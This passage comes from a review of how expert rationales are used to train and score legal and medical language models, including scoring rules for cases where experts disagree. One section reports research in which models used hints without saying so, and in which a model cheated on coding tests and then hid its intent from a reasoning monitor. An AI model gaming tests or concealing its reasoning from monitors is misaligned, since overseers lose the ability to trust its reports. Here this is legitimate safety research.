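One of the paper's examples illustrates the second problem. A liver transplant patient developed psychosis, and the clinicians diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out three other causes. The fine-tuned Llama reached the same diagnosis and scored three out of three for recall. But its rationale also ruled out transplant rejection because the patient, who might not have been taking his medication, had low levels of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus. Low levels would make rejection a more likely explanation. The model had learned the wording clinicians use to rule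 out a cause, including the opening "We first considered", but applied it to evidence in favor of one.

### Expert solutions and model-written reasoning

Most medical language models learn to reason from examples that people wrote or that developers collected from commercial models, according to *Beyond Distillation* (2025). Researchers have compared the two kinds of example most closely in mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

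In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), Du, Kisačanin and colleagues asked former competition mathematicians to solve 50 problems and document their thinking in detail. The volunteers revised their solutions three times. They added false starts and simple special cases, and finally put the steps in the order someone might discover them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each version and compared the results with those from training on solutions to the same problems by QwQ, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

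| The 50 training solutions | Correct on new problems, average attempt | Correct by majority vote of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, in order of discovery | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Human, edited by a language model | 7.8–10.0% | 15.6–18.0% |
| QwQ, right answers | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| QwQ, wrong answers | 21.2% | 33.6% |

QwQ's solutions were far more useful as training data than the human ones, even when QwQ's answers were wrong. The model apparently learned a way of working from them rather than facts about the problems. Removing the ten most common phrases such as "but wait" barely changed the result, so the benefit did not depend on those phrases. Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions varied too much in style because several people wrote them. QwQ also comes from the same developer as the model being trained, so its text was probably closer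 to what that model would already write.

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) give another explanation in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*. Experts write solutions for human readers, who can fill in routine steps. In one geometry solution, the expert uses the fact that an angle is acute but leaves out the proof, which a trained reader can supply. A model trained to imitate the text learns to assert the fact at that point, whether or not it could have derived it. On a new problem, it may then assert something false just as readily. The internists who explained a heart infection in a few broad concepts left similar gaps.

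In one set of experiments, training a model directly on written solutions made it worse at new problems than it had been before the training. The researchers then gave the model each solution and asked it to work through the problem in full, as if for the first time. The resulting text was about four times as long and filled in many missing steps, but it had a different kind of gap. Because the model had been given the result, it sometimes forced a derivation to reach it. An annotator who knows how a case ended can likewise force the reasoning to fit the outcome.

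To discourage this, Mendes and colleagues replaced the usual fine-tuning loss. At each word, they compared the student model with two other copies of itself, one that sees the full solution and one that sees only its intermediate results. KL is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

loss = Σ [KL(student, copy with full solution) − γ × KL(student, copy with results only)]

The first term of the loss pulls the student towards reasoning that follows the expert, and the second, with γ set at 0.1, pushes it away from text that jumps from one result to the next. On recent problems from a US mathematics competition, the share that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 51.7 to 63.3 per cent, but its accuracy on a single attempt did not improve (9.8 per cent before and 8.8 after). With the usual loss, models did best on the problems they had trained on and worse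 on new ones. There is good evidence that imitating polished solutions does harm in difficult mathematics.

It is less clear whether this extends to medicine. When Mendes and colleagues tried their method on a test of answers to health questions, the total score stayed at 0.16. *S-Chain* (2025) found that experts had an advantage in medical imaging. Its experts locate a lesion, describe it, grade it and then classify the image, always in that order. Models that learned from these steps were 4 to 5 per cent more accurate than models that learned from reasoning by GPT-4.1. The expert annotations show the model where to look, which GPT-4.1 may have got wrong. The two results are compatible if experts help most when they supply information a model lacks, and least when they leave out steps it needs.

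Some developers of medical models generate reasoning with the method that caused forced derivations in mathematics. For *ClinicalGPT-R1* (2025), when a model could not reach the right diagnosis after repeated attempts, the developers gave it the answer and had it write the reasoning. They then smoothed the text with words such as "hmm" and "wait". For *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a model simulated an expert's reasoning from existing notes, including the alternatives the expert might have weighed. The result reads like a clinician's thinking, but no clinician supplied it. The findings in mathematics suggest that such data may teach medical models to argue towards a known answer, but these projects did not test this.

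*LeAct* (2026) applies a related idea to experts that can't explain their decisions, such as a poker program. A language model writes possible reasoning for the program's moves, and the researchers filter it against what the program did. This supplies training data without human annotators. But reasoning that fits a move may not be how the program chose it, just as an outside lawyer's argument for a ruling may not be the court's.

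### Why a better explanation can leave the decision unchanged

Suppose the developers in the invented case fine-tune their model on the outside lawyer's explanations. The model states its prediction y first and then writes the explanation r. The loss separates into two parts:

−log p(y, r | x) = −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y)

The model can reduce the second part by learning how lawyers defend a finding of violation, without changing how it reaches that finding. It could still predict from the country's name while writing fluently about identical court orders. A panel of lawyers would find the explanation more convincing, so plausibility would rise, but deleting the country's name would lower the model's confidence as sharply as before.

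Putting the explanation before the prediction helps only partly. The prediction can then depend on the explanation, but it can also depend on anything else in the case, including the country's name. Training on the lawyer's explanations would not teach the model to say when it has used the name, because she would never give the name as a reason.

Experiments show that a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

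This experiment does not show that imitating experts caused the omissions. The closest evidence on the effect of training comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. At first it often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for such statements, it learned to stop making them but still cheated often.

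That shows rewarding reasoning for how it looks can cause harm. A reward for matching an expert's rationale would apply similar pressure, because a model would lose points for writing down a reason that no expert would mention. It might have the same effect in law or medicine, but that is still an inference.

Sometimes, though, a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes this kind of reasoning from reasoning that justifies an answer. When a task was hard enough that models had to work through it in writing, they had difficulty hiding what they were doing. A professor's hint requires no such work, so a model can use it without writing about it. Much legal and medical prediction may be closer to the hint, since a model can often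 guess the usual outcome of a type of case without working through the arguments.

Developers can test a model's decisions without relying on what it writes. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers had language models edit individual findings in a case and measured how far the probability of each diagnosis moved. If a model names a rash as its main reason but is just as confident once the rash is removed, the stated reason is doubtful. The researchers used these measurements to guide a discussion among several copies of a model, which improved diagnostic accuracy on three datasets, including MedCaseReasoning. Two physicians on the research team judged the resulting explanations more coherent than ordinary ones.

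The same kind of edit could show whether expert rationales change how a model decides. Developers would train two copies of a model on the same rulings, include the lawyers' reasons for only one, and then test both on new cases with altered facts. If removing a paragraph like 12 affected the decisions of the copy trained with reasons more than the other copy's, and changing the country affected them less, the copy trained with reasons would have learned more than how lawyers write.

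## How should a model's explanation be scored when experts disagree?

The right scoring method depends on whether a good explanation has to match one particular expert, match any competent expert, or convince the experts who read it. No method removes the disagreement, and several hide it. With any method, a model's score means little until developers know what score a second expert would get on the same test.

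### One explanation, scores from 0 to 1

In the invented detention case, suppose the research team asks two new lawyers to mark the facts behind the strongest ground for the ruling. Lawyer C marks paragraph 12, because a court must give fresh reasons each time it prolongs detention. Lawyer D marks paragraphs 15 and 19, because a man can't properly challenge his detention if his lawyer can't see the file and the court takes eleven weeks to reply. Either ground would justify the ruling, and each lawyer accepts the other's. One model marks 15 and 19, and another marks all three paragraphs. The table gives the models' F1 scores.

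| Reference | Model marks 15 and 19 | Model marks 12, 15 and 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer C (12) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lawyer D (15 and 19) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Better of the two scores | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Union (12, 15 and 19) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Intersection (empty) | No score | No score |

With a single reference, the first model scores 0 or 1 depending on which lawyer the team hired. This method assumes that there is one right rationale, or that only the chosen expert's matters.

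Taking the higher of the two scores assumes that matching one complete argument is enough. Under this rule, extra references can raise a score but never lower it, so results from a dataset with two references per case aren't comparable with results from one with five. A model can also score higher by matching a careless annotator.

Researchers can instead merge the rationales. If they take the union, they assume that a good explanation mentions every ground that any expert raised. That suits a lawyer who wants a checklist for an appeal, but lawyer C's own rationale would score only 0.50 against the union. The union also doesn't record how the paragraphs fit together, so a model that marked 12 and 15 would score 0.80, the same as the first model, even though it would leave the second ground incomplete. Researchers who take the intersection assume that the essential facts are the ones everyone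 marks, and the intersection can only shrink as more annotators join. Those who ask a third lawyer to adjudicate assume that her judgement is better than C's or D's. If she picks C's ground, the first model scores 0 again.

Another option is to keep the whole distribution of answers. If six out of ten lawyers chose C's ground and four chose D's, the panel formula from medical exams would give the first model 4/6, or 0.67. This assumes that more popular reasons are better. Someone also has to decide which rationales count as the same answer, which is easy for ratings from −2 to +2 and much harder for arguments.

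The remaining methods need no reference rationale. Experts can rate the model's explanation, which assumes that they can recognise a good reason they would not have given themselves. Or they can write scoring criteria in advance, in which case two lawyers might agree on the criteria but weight them differently. If lawyer C gave two points for noticing the lack of fresh reasons and one each for the case file and the delay, the first model would get two points out of four. If lawyer D gave one point for the lack of fresh reasons and two each for the others, the same model would get four out of five.

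### Do passages that satisfy the model satisfy a lawyer?

Namazov and colleagues used direct rating to check explanations that had already been scored by deletion tests. They trained a classifier based on a legal version of BERT to predict whether the Strasbourg court found a violation. Its F1 was 0.77 on a dataset with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. They then used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC searches for a short set of passages that yields the same prediction on its own and whose removal changes the prediction. ISR scores the words of each case with seven techniques and keeps the set of passages whose removal changes the classifier's output most.

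The study normalised the two deletion tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, against a blank text, in which a mask covers every word, so that higher is better on both. If the other probabilities lie between those for the full text x and the blank text, the two measures for passages R and prediction y are:

normalised sufficiency = [p(y | R) − p(y | blank)] / [p(y | x) − p(y | blank)]

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(y | x) − p(y | x without R)] / [p(y | x) − p(y | blank)]

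Suppose the classifier gives a violation a probability of 0.90 with the full text and 0.50 with a blank one, so the text adds 0.40. With the passages alone, the probability is 0.74, which is 0.24 above the blank text, so sufficiency is 0.24/0.40, or 0.60. With everything except the passages, it is 0.58, which is 0.32 below the full text, so comprehensiveness is 0.32/0.40, or 0.80. MaRC's averages were close to these scores.

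| Source of the passages | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 of predictions from the passages alone | Sets that passed both of Expert B's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | – |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 1 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 3 of 10 |
| Expert A | – | – | – | 8 of 10 |

MaRC scored well on both deletion measures, while ISR scored well only on comprehensiveness. This is partly because each method selects passages using a criterion close to the measures it scores well on. MaRC's passages preserved the classifier's confidence better than its accuracy. When the classifier was given only those passages, its F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.58, not far above the 0.51 for random passages.

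For the last column, Expert A marked the facts supporting a violation in ten cases, knowing that the court had found one in each. Five cases were about fair trials and five about private and family life. Expert B then judged 30 sets of passages, one from Expert A and one from each method for every case, without seeing the rest of the text. Expert B assessed whether the passages together supported a violation and whether they contained more or less everything needed to infer one. Four legal experts had developed these criteria on twelve pilot decisions.

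Seven of MaRC's ten sets of passages and nine of ISR's failed both criteria. According to the case-by-case verdicts in the study's appendix, two of Expert A's did too, so a fair benchmark for a model is about eight out of ten. In five cases Expert A's passages passed and MaRC's failed, and the reverse never happened. If the two were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The evidence against ISR is stronger, with seven such cases and none in reverse.

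Expert B gave the same answer to both questions for all 30 sets, even though a few relevant facts should be able to support a violation without establishing it. Expert B may have treated the two questions as one.

Expert B could probably also tell which passages a lawyer had chosen. Expert A marked 91 passages, which were whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches. MaRC produced 168 shorter ones, and both MaRC and ISR often cut a clause in half. Expert B described ISR's passages from a Russian eviction case as "random words". The classifier may have relied on irrelevant facts in that case, or ISR may have cut up relevant ones. Researchers could tell these two possibilities apart by expanding every fragment to its full sentence before an expert sees it.

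### Can a language model stand in for the expert?

The expert work in this study cost thousands of euros for ten cases. To test whether a language model could do it instead, Namazov and colleagues gave Expert B's task to three small models. The table shows each model's kappa with Expert B and, in brackets, the 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Judge | Do the passages support a violation? | Are they sufficient? |
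|---|---|---|
| SaulLM 7B, trained on legal text | 0.23 (−0.10 to 0.54) | 0.19 (−0.16 to 0.53) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 (−0.22 to 0.49) | 0.29 (0.00 to 0.57) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 (−0.32 to 0.30) | −0.12 (−0.41 to 0.20) |

Every interval includes zero. The best result, 0.29, came from Llama, which rated only three of the 30 sets sufficient. Giving the judges four of Expert B's other verdicts as examples did not raise the best score on either question.

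Such judges can fail by filling gaps in the text with a typical story, as Mistral apparently did in the Russian eviction case. Without examples, it judged that ISR's fragments supported a violation because the family had not received adequate reasons for the eviction. However, the fragments contain nothing about the reasons for the eviction.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far stronger, so the kappas are a poor guide to what current models could do. A new test would still need more than 30 items and more than one expert. With only one Expert B, a judge that disagrees may be wrong, or may just be giving the answer a different lawyer would give.

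### What experts reward when they rate explanations

In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish (2026) scored explanations by expert ratings rather than by overlap with reference rationales. Their system uses a language model to extract each legal decision from the record of an Indian appeal, predict the outcome and explain it under five headings, from the facts to the conclusion. They chose ratings because the reference rationales in ILDC and PredEx aren't structured this way, so even a very good explanation might share few words with them.

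Three practising advocates with seven or eight years' experience rated 25 explanations from each of four models. They scored each one from 1 to 5 on clarity, usefulness to a lawyer, and linking, which is how well the explanation connected the facts to the predicted outcome. The table compares their ratings with ROUGE-L scores on PredEx.

| Model used in Vichara | ROUGE-L | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness |
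|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.195 | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.194 | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.188 | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.175 | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 |

Qwen came first on most of the overlap measures, but GPT-4o mini came first on all three ratings. The two nearly tied on ROUGE-L, although the advocates rated them more than 1.5 points apart on linking.

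The advocates also agreed fairly well, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.63 to 0.70. Agreement was lower, at 0.24, between the two human rights experts in RaVE, who had to choose passages themselves. The tasks and measures differ, but the contrast makes sense because two lawyers who would write different explanations can both recognise a third as sound.

They may also both reward a plausible defence of the wrong result. The advocates scored linking against the predicted outcome, whether or not the court had reached it. GPT-4o mini predicted about 80 per cent of cases correctly, so if its 25 explanations were typical, about five of them defended a wrong prediction. The 75 ratings averaged 4.96 out of 5, with only three points lost in total, so those explanations must have received nearly full marks too. Such ratings measure plausibility, and developers need to report them separately for right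 and wrong predictions.

Physicians' ratings have a different weakness, which Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *CQA-EVAL* by varying how much text a rater judged at once. They took 100 patients' questions from a health app, each with answers from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers, three per answer, sometimes judging a whole answer and sometimes one sentence at a time. The table shows how much the physicians agreed.

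| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

These figures are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that guessing raters would use every category equally often. It can therefore stay high when nearly all answers fall into one category, as they did for correctness, and it isn't comparable with Cohen's kappa. The differences between the rows are still informative. Physicians can agree on whether a statement is true, but to judge whether an answer leaves out a risk, each must first decide which risks it should have mentioned. Anyone who rates an explanation for completeness has the same problem.

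The physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged single sentences. GPT-4's scores changed less, from 0.92 to 0.98. The physicians' answers were the shortest of the three kinds, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for substance. A terse explanation from an experienced internist could score lower than a longer one from a model for the same reason.

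Judging an answer sentence by sentence took about twice as long as judging it as a whole (460 seconds compared with 239). But ratings of three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings of six, so sampling would save most of the extra time. Sampling works best for factual accuracy, because a sample of sentences can't show whether an argument holds together.

### Scoring against expert-written steps

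Criteria written in advance make ratings more uniform, because every rater looks for the same things. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* introduced MedThink-Bench, which has 500 difficult medical questions from existing exams and datasets. Two physicians independently listed the reasoning steps for each question, and a third resolved their disagreements. A language model then checks which of these steps appear in another model's explanation, and the score is the share of steps it finds.

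Experts also scored the explanations of twelve models. For each model, the benchmark's makers correlated the experts' scores with those from several automatic methods.

| Automatic method | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Language model with the expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Language model without them | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Measures of text similarity | −0.17 to 0.45 |

Without the steps, the judge scored the twelve models much too high, with averages between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. With the steps, it produced scores close to the experts' in about a twelfth of the time. The scores still depended on which model was the judge. Larger models scored one set of explanations between 0.52 and 0.55, but three small ones scored the same set between 0.70 and 0.89.

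The human graders checked for the same annotated steps as the language model grader, so the high correlations show only that a language model can tell whether a listed step is present. The list may still omit good ways to reach the answer. If a physician would rule out a clot with a blood test but the listed step is a scan, a model that chooses the blood test loses the point from both the human and language model graders.

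Like the recall measure in MedCaseReasoning, this score does not penalise wrong or irrelevant steps. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, had the highest reasoning score, 0.77, but answered only 38 per cent of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 ranked lower for reasoning but answered 69 per cent correctly. The benchmark's makers point out that partly sound reasoning can lead to a wrong answer, and that some right answers follow from bad reasoning. But MedGemma may also have written more and so mentioned more of the steps, or o3 may have reached right answers by routes the physicians had not listed. An expert would have to read o3's correct answers with low reasoning scores to tell whether it did.

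OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) partly deals with the recall problem by including criteria that subtract points, for example for dangerous advice. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each of its 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI used a language model to check which criteria each answer met, and reported that the model's judgments agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians' judgments agreed with one another. That is a sensible standard for a judge, but it also means that physicians disagree over whether an answer meets a criterion, even when another physician wrote it.

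### Whose reasons do models match?

A model's score can also depend on which group of people supplied the references. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) tested this with online workers on ordinary language tasks. It analysed annotations from 744 people in six equally sized groups, defined by age (below 36 or above 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). Participants classified sentences as positive or negative or answered common-sense questions, and marked the words behind each choice. Each person labelled about ten items, and every item received one annotation from each group.

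The researchers then extracted rationales from 16 language models. To compare a model with a group, they took the model's highest-scoring words, up to the share of a sentence that the group typically marked, so that a group would not score badly just because its members marked fewer words. They compared rationales only where people had agreed on the label, but the groups still differed systematically in the words they marked. The models generally matched older and white annotators best. If anything, larger models' rationales agreed less with people's.

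The study's models are related to BERT, and none of its annotators were experts, but its design would transfer easily to law or medicine. Developers could compare a model's explanations separately with those of common-law and civil-law lawyers, or with those of surgeons and family doctors. A model that matched surgeons much better than family doctors might have an excellent average score and still give family doctors explanations they find hard to use. Developers could not detect this from a dataset that identifies its annotators only as "experts".

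### Separating errors from legitimate differences

Researchers who keep every rationale will keep some mistakes, but they can reduce the number by having annotators review one another's reasons. Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this for *VariErr NLI* (2024). Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote an explanation for each label. In a second round, all four judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label.

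The second round separates real differences in interpretation from errors, which look identical in a table of labels. An unusual label probably reflects a real difference if the annotator still accepts her own explanation when she sees it again. A label counts as an error in the dataset if none of the people who chose it still accepts the explanation they gave. The other three annotators also judge whether each explanation is acceptable.

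In the detention case, the law student who marked paragraphs 19 and 23 might see on review that weight loss in prison belongs under a different right, and withdraw 23. Lawyer C would probably keep paragraph 12 and also accept lawyer D's paragraphs 15 and 19. The team could then remove one mistake and keep both grounds, which no overlap formula could do.

Review works less well when some annotators have more authority than others. A student may withdraw a sound reason because a professor rejected it, so reviewers should judge anonymously and before any discussion. Four lawyers from the same school may also reject a good argument because none of them learned it there.

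Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, used the explanations in VariErr and a similar dataset, LiveNLI, to find where annotators diverge. They sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, factual knowledge or the absence of any mention in the text. Two people independently classified a sample of the explanations and agreed with a kappa of about 0.8. The table shows how often two annotators gave the same kind of reason for an item.

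| How the four annotators' labels divided | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 76% | 62% |
| Three against one | 60% | 56% |
| Two against two | 56% | 60% |
| Three different labels | 50% | 54% |

Even when all four annotators chose the same label, many pairs of annotators gave different kinds of reasons. When the four used three different labels, about half the pairs still reasoned in the same way. For example, two annotators might both notice that the first sentence never mentions something in the second, but one calls this neutral and the other calls it a contradiction because they differ only over how to apply the labels.

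Individual habits explain some of the variation. One LiveNLI annotator made inferences from general knowledge in 54 per cent of explanations, compared with 16 and 20 per cent for two others. A reference rationale from a single annotator therefore reflects that person's habits as well as the reasons for the answer, and a model can raise its score by learning those habits.

### One authoritative reference, or all of them?

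Scoring against a single reference is easiest to justify when an institution has already settled the question. A court has one set of official reasons, and if the test is whether a model can report those reasons, an outside lawyer's better argument is a wrong answer. Clear clinical guidelines can also settle the question in medicine. A single reference also gives developers a stable target and a person who can defend it. An arbiter can remove obvious misreadings, such as confusing the two sides in an appeal.

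Keeping several rationales makes more sense when competent people would accept more than one. An adjudicated reference, such as ER-Reason's, looks equally certain whether the experts were unanimous or evenly split.

A small set of rationales is still a rough sample of a profession. If 20 per cent of lawyers would rely on a particular ground, three randomly chosen annotators will all miss it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With ten annotators, the chance falls to 11 per cent. Dataset makers who can afford only three should not present the spread of their answers as the profession's view. They also need a way to credit a good reason that none of the three thought of, and the cheapest is probably to have experts rate a sample of low-scoring explanations.

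The better argument for keeping disagreement is that researchers can still merge separate rationales later, by union, majority vote or adjudication, but can't recover them from a merged version. The team has already paid for the separate rationales, so storing them costs almost nothing. The dataset can also include an arbiter's decision as an additional layer, as it did in the Czech project on judicial arguments.

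Developers can score the model under more than one rule and report whether the ranking changes. They should also score each expert the same way, against the remaining experts. With five experts, each is compared with four references, so the model should also be compared with four at a time. Otherwise the model has an extra chance to find a match and may outscore a human expert for that reason alone.

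### What a dataset should record about its annotators

Most of these comparisons require the dataset to keep a stable code for each annotator and their rationale from before any discussion. A useful record for lawyer D would include her nine years of practice in human rights law, the country where she trained, and the fact that she had no part in the case. It would also show that she read only the facts, knew that the court had found a violation, and had to mark the strongest ground. Finally, it would include her view of the ruling.

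The record should continue after the first round and show whether D still accepted her rationale, what she thought of C's, who settled the difference, and whether that person chose one version or combined them. Recording her confidence and the time she spent helps users tell a considered minority view from a hurried one. If she used a language model to draft her explanation, users need to know, since another model might otherwise get credit for resembling the one she used.

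Dataset makers should also say how they know these things. Bologna and colleagues checked the credentials of physicians they had hired through a freelance website, but acknowledge that some could be outdated, overstated or false. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that many workers gave a different ethnicity in the survey than in their recruitment profiles, often because they identify with more than one group. The researchers left these workers out of the analysis but published their annotations.

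Detailed records about annotators can identify them, especially when a dataset has five annotators from one law faculty. A physician may not want colleagues or patients' lawyers to know that she misjudged a case. Broad categories, such as five to ten years of practice, protect her better than exact dates and still let researchers compare groups. If even these would identify her, the dataset's publishers can release her rationales under a code and share her background details only with researchers who agree to keep them confidential.
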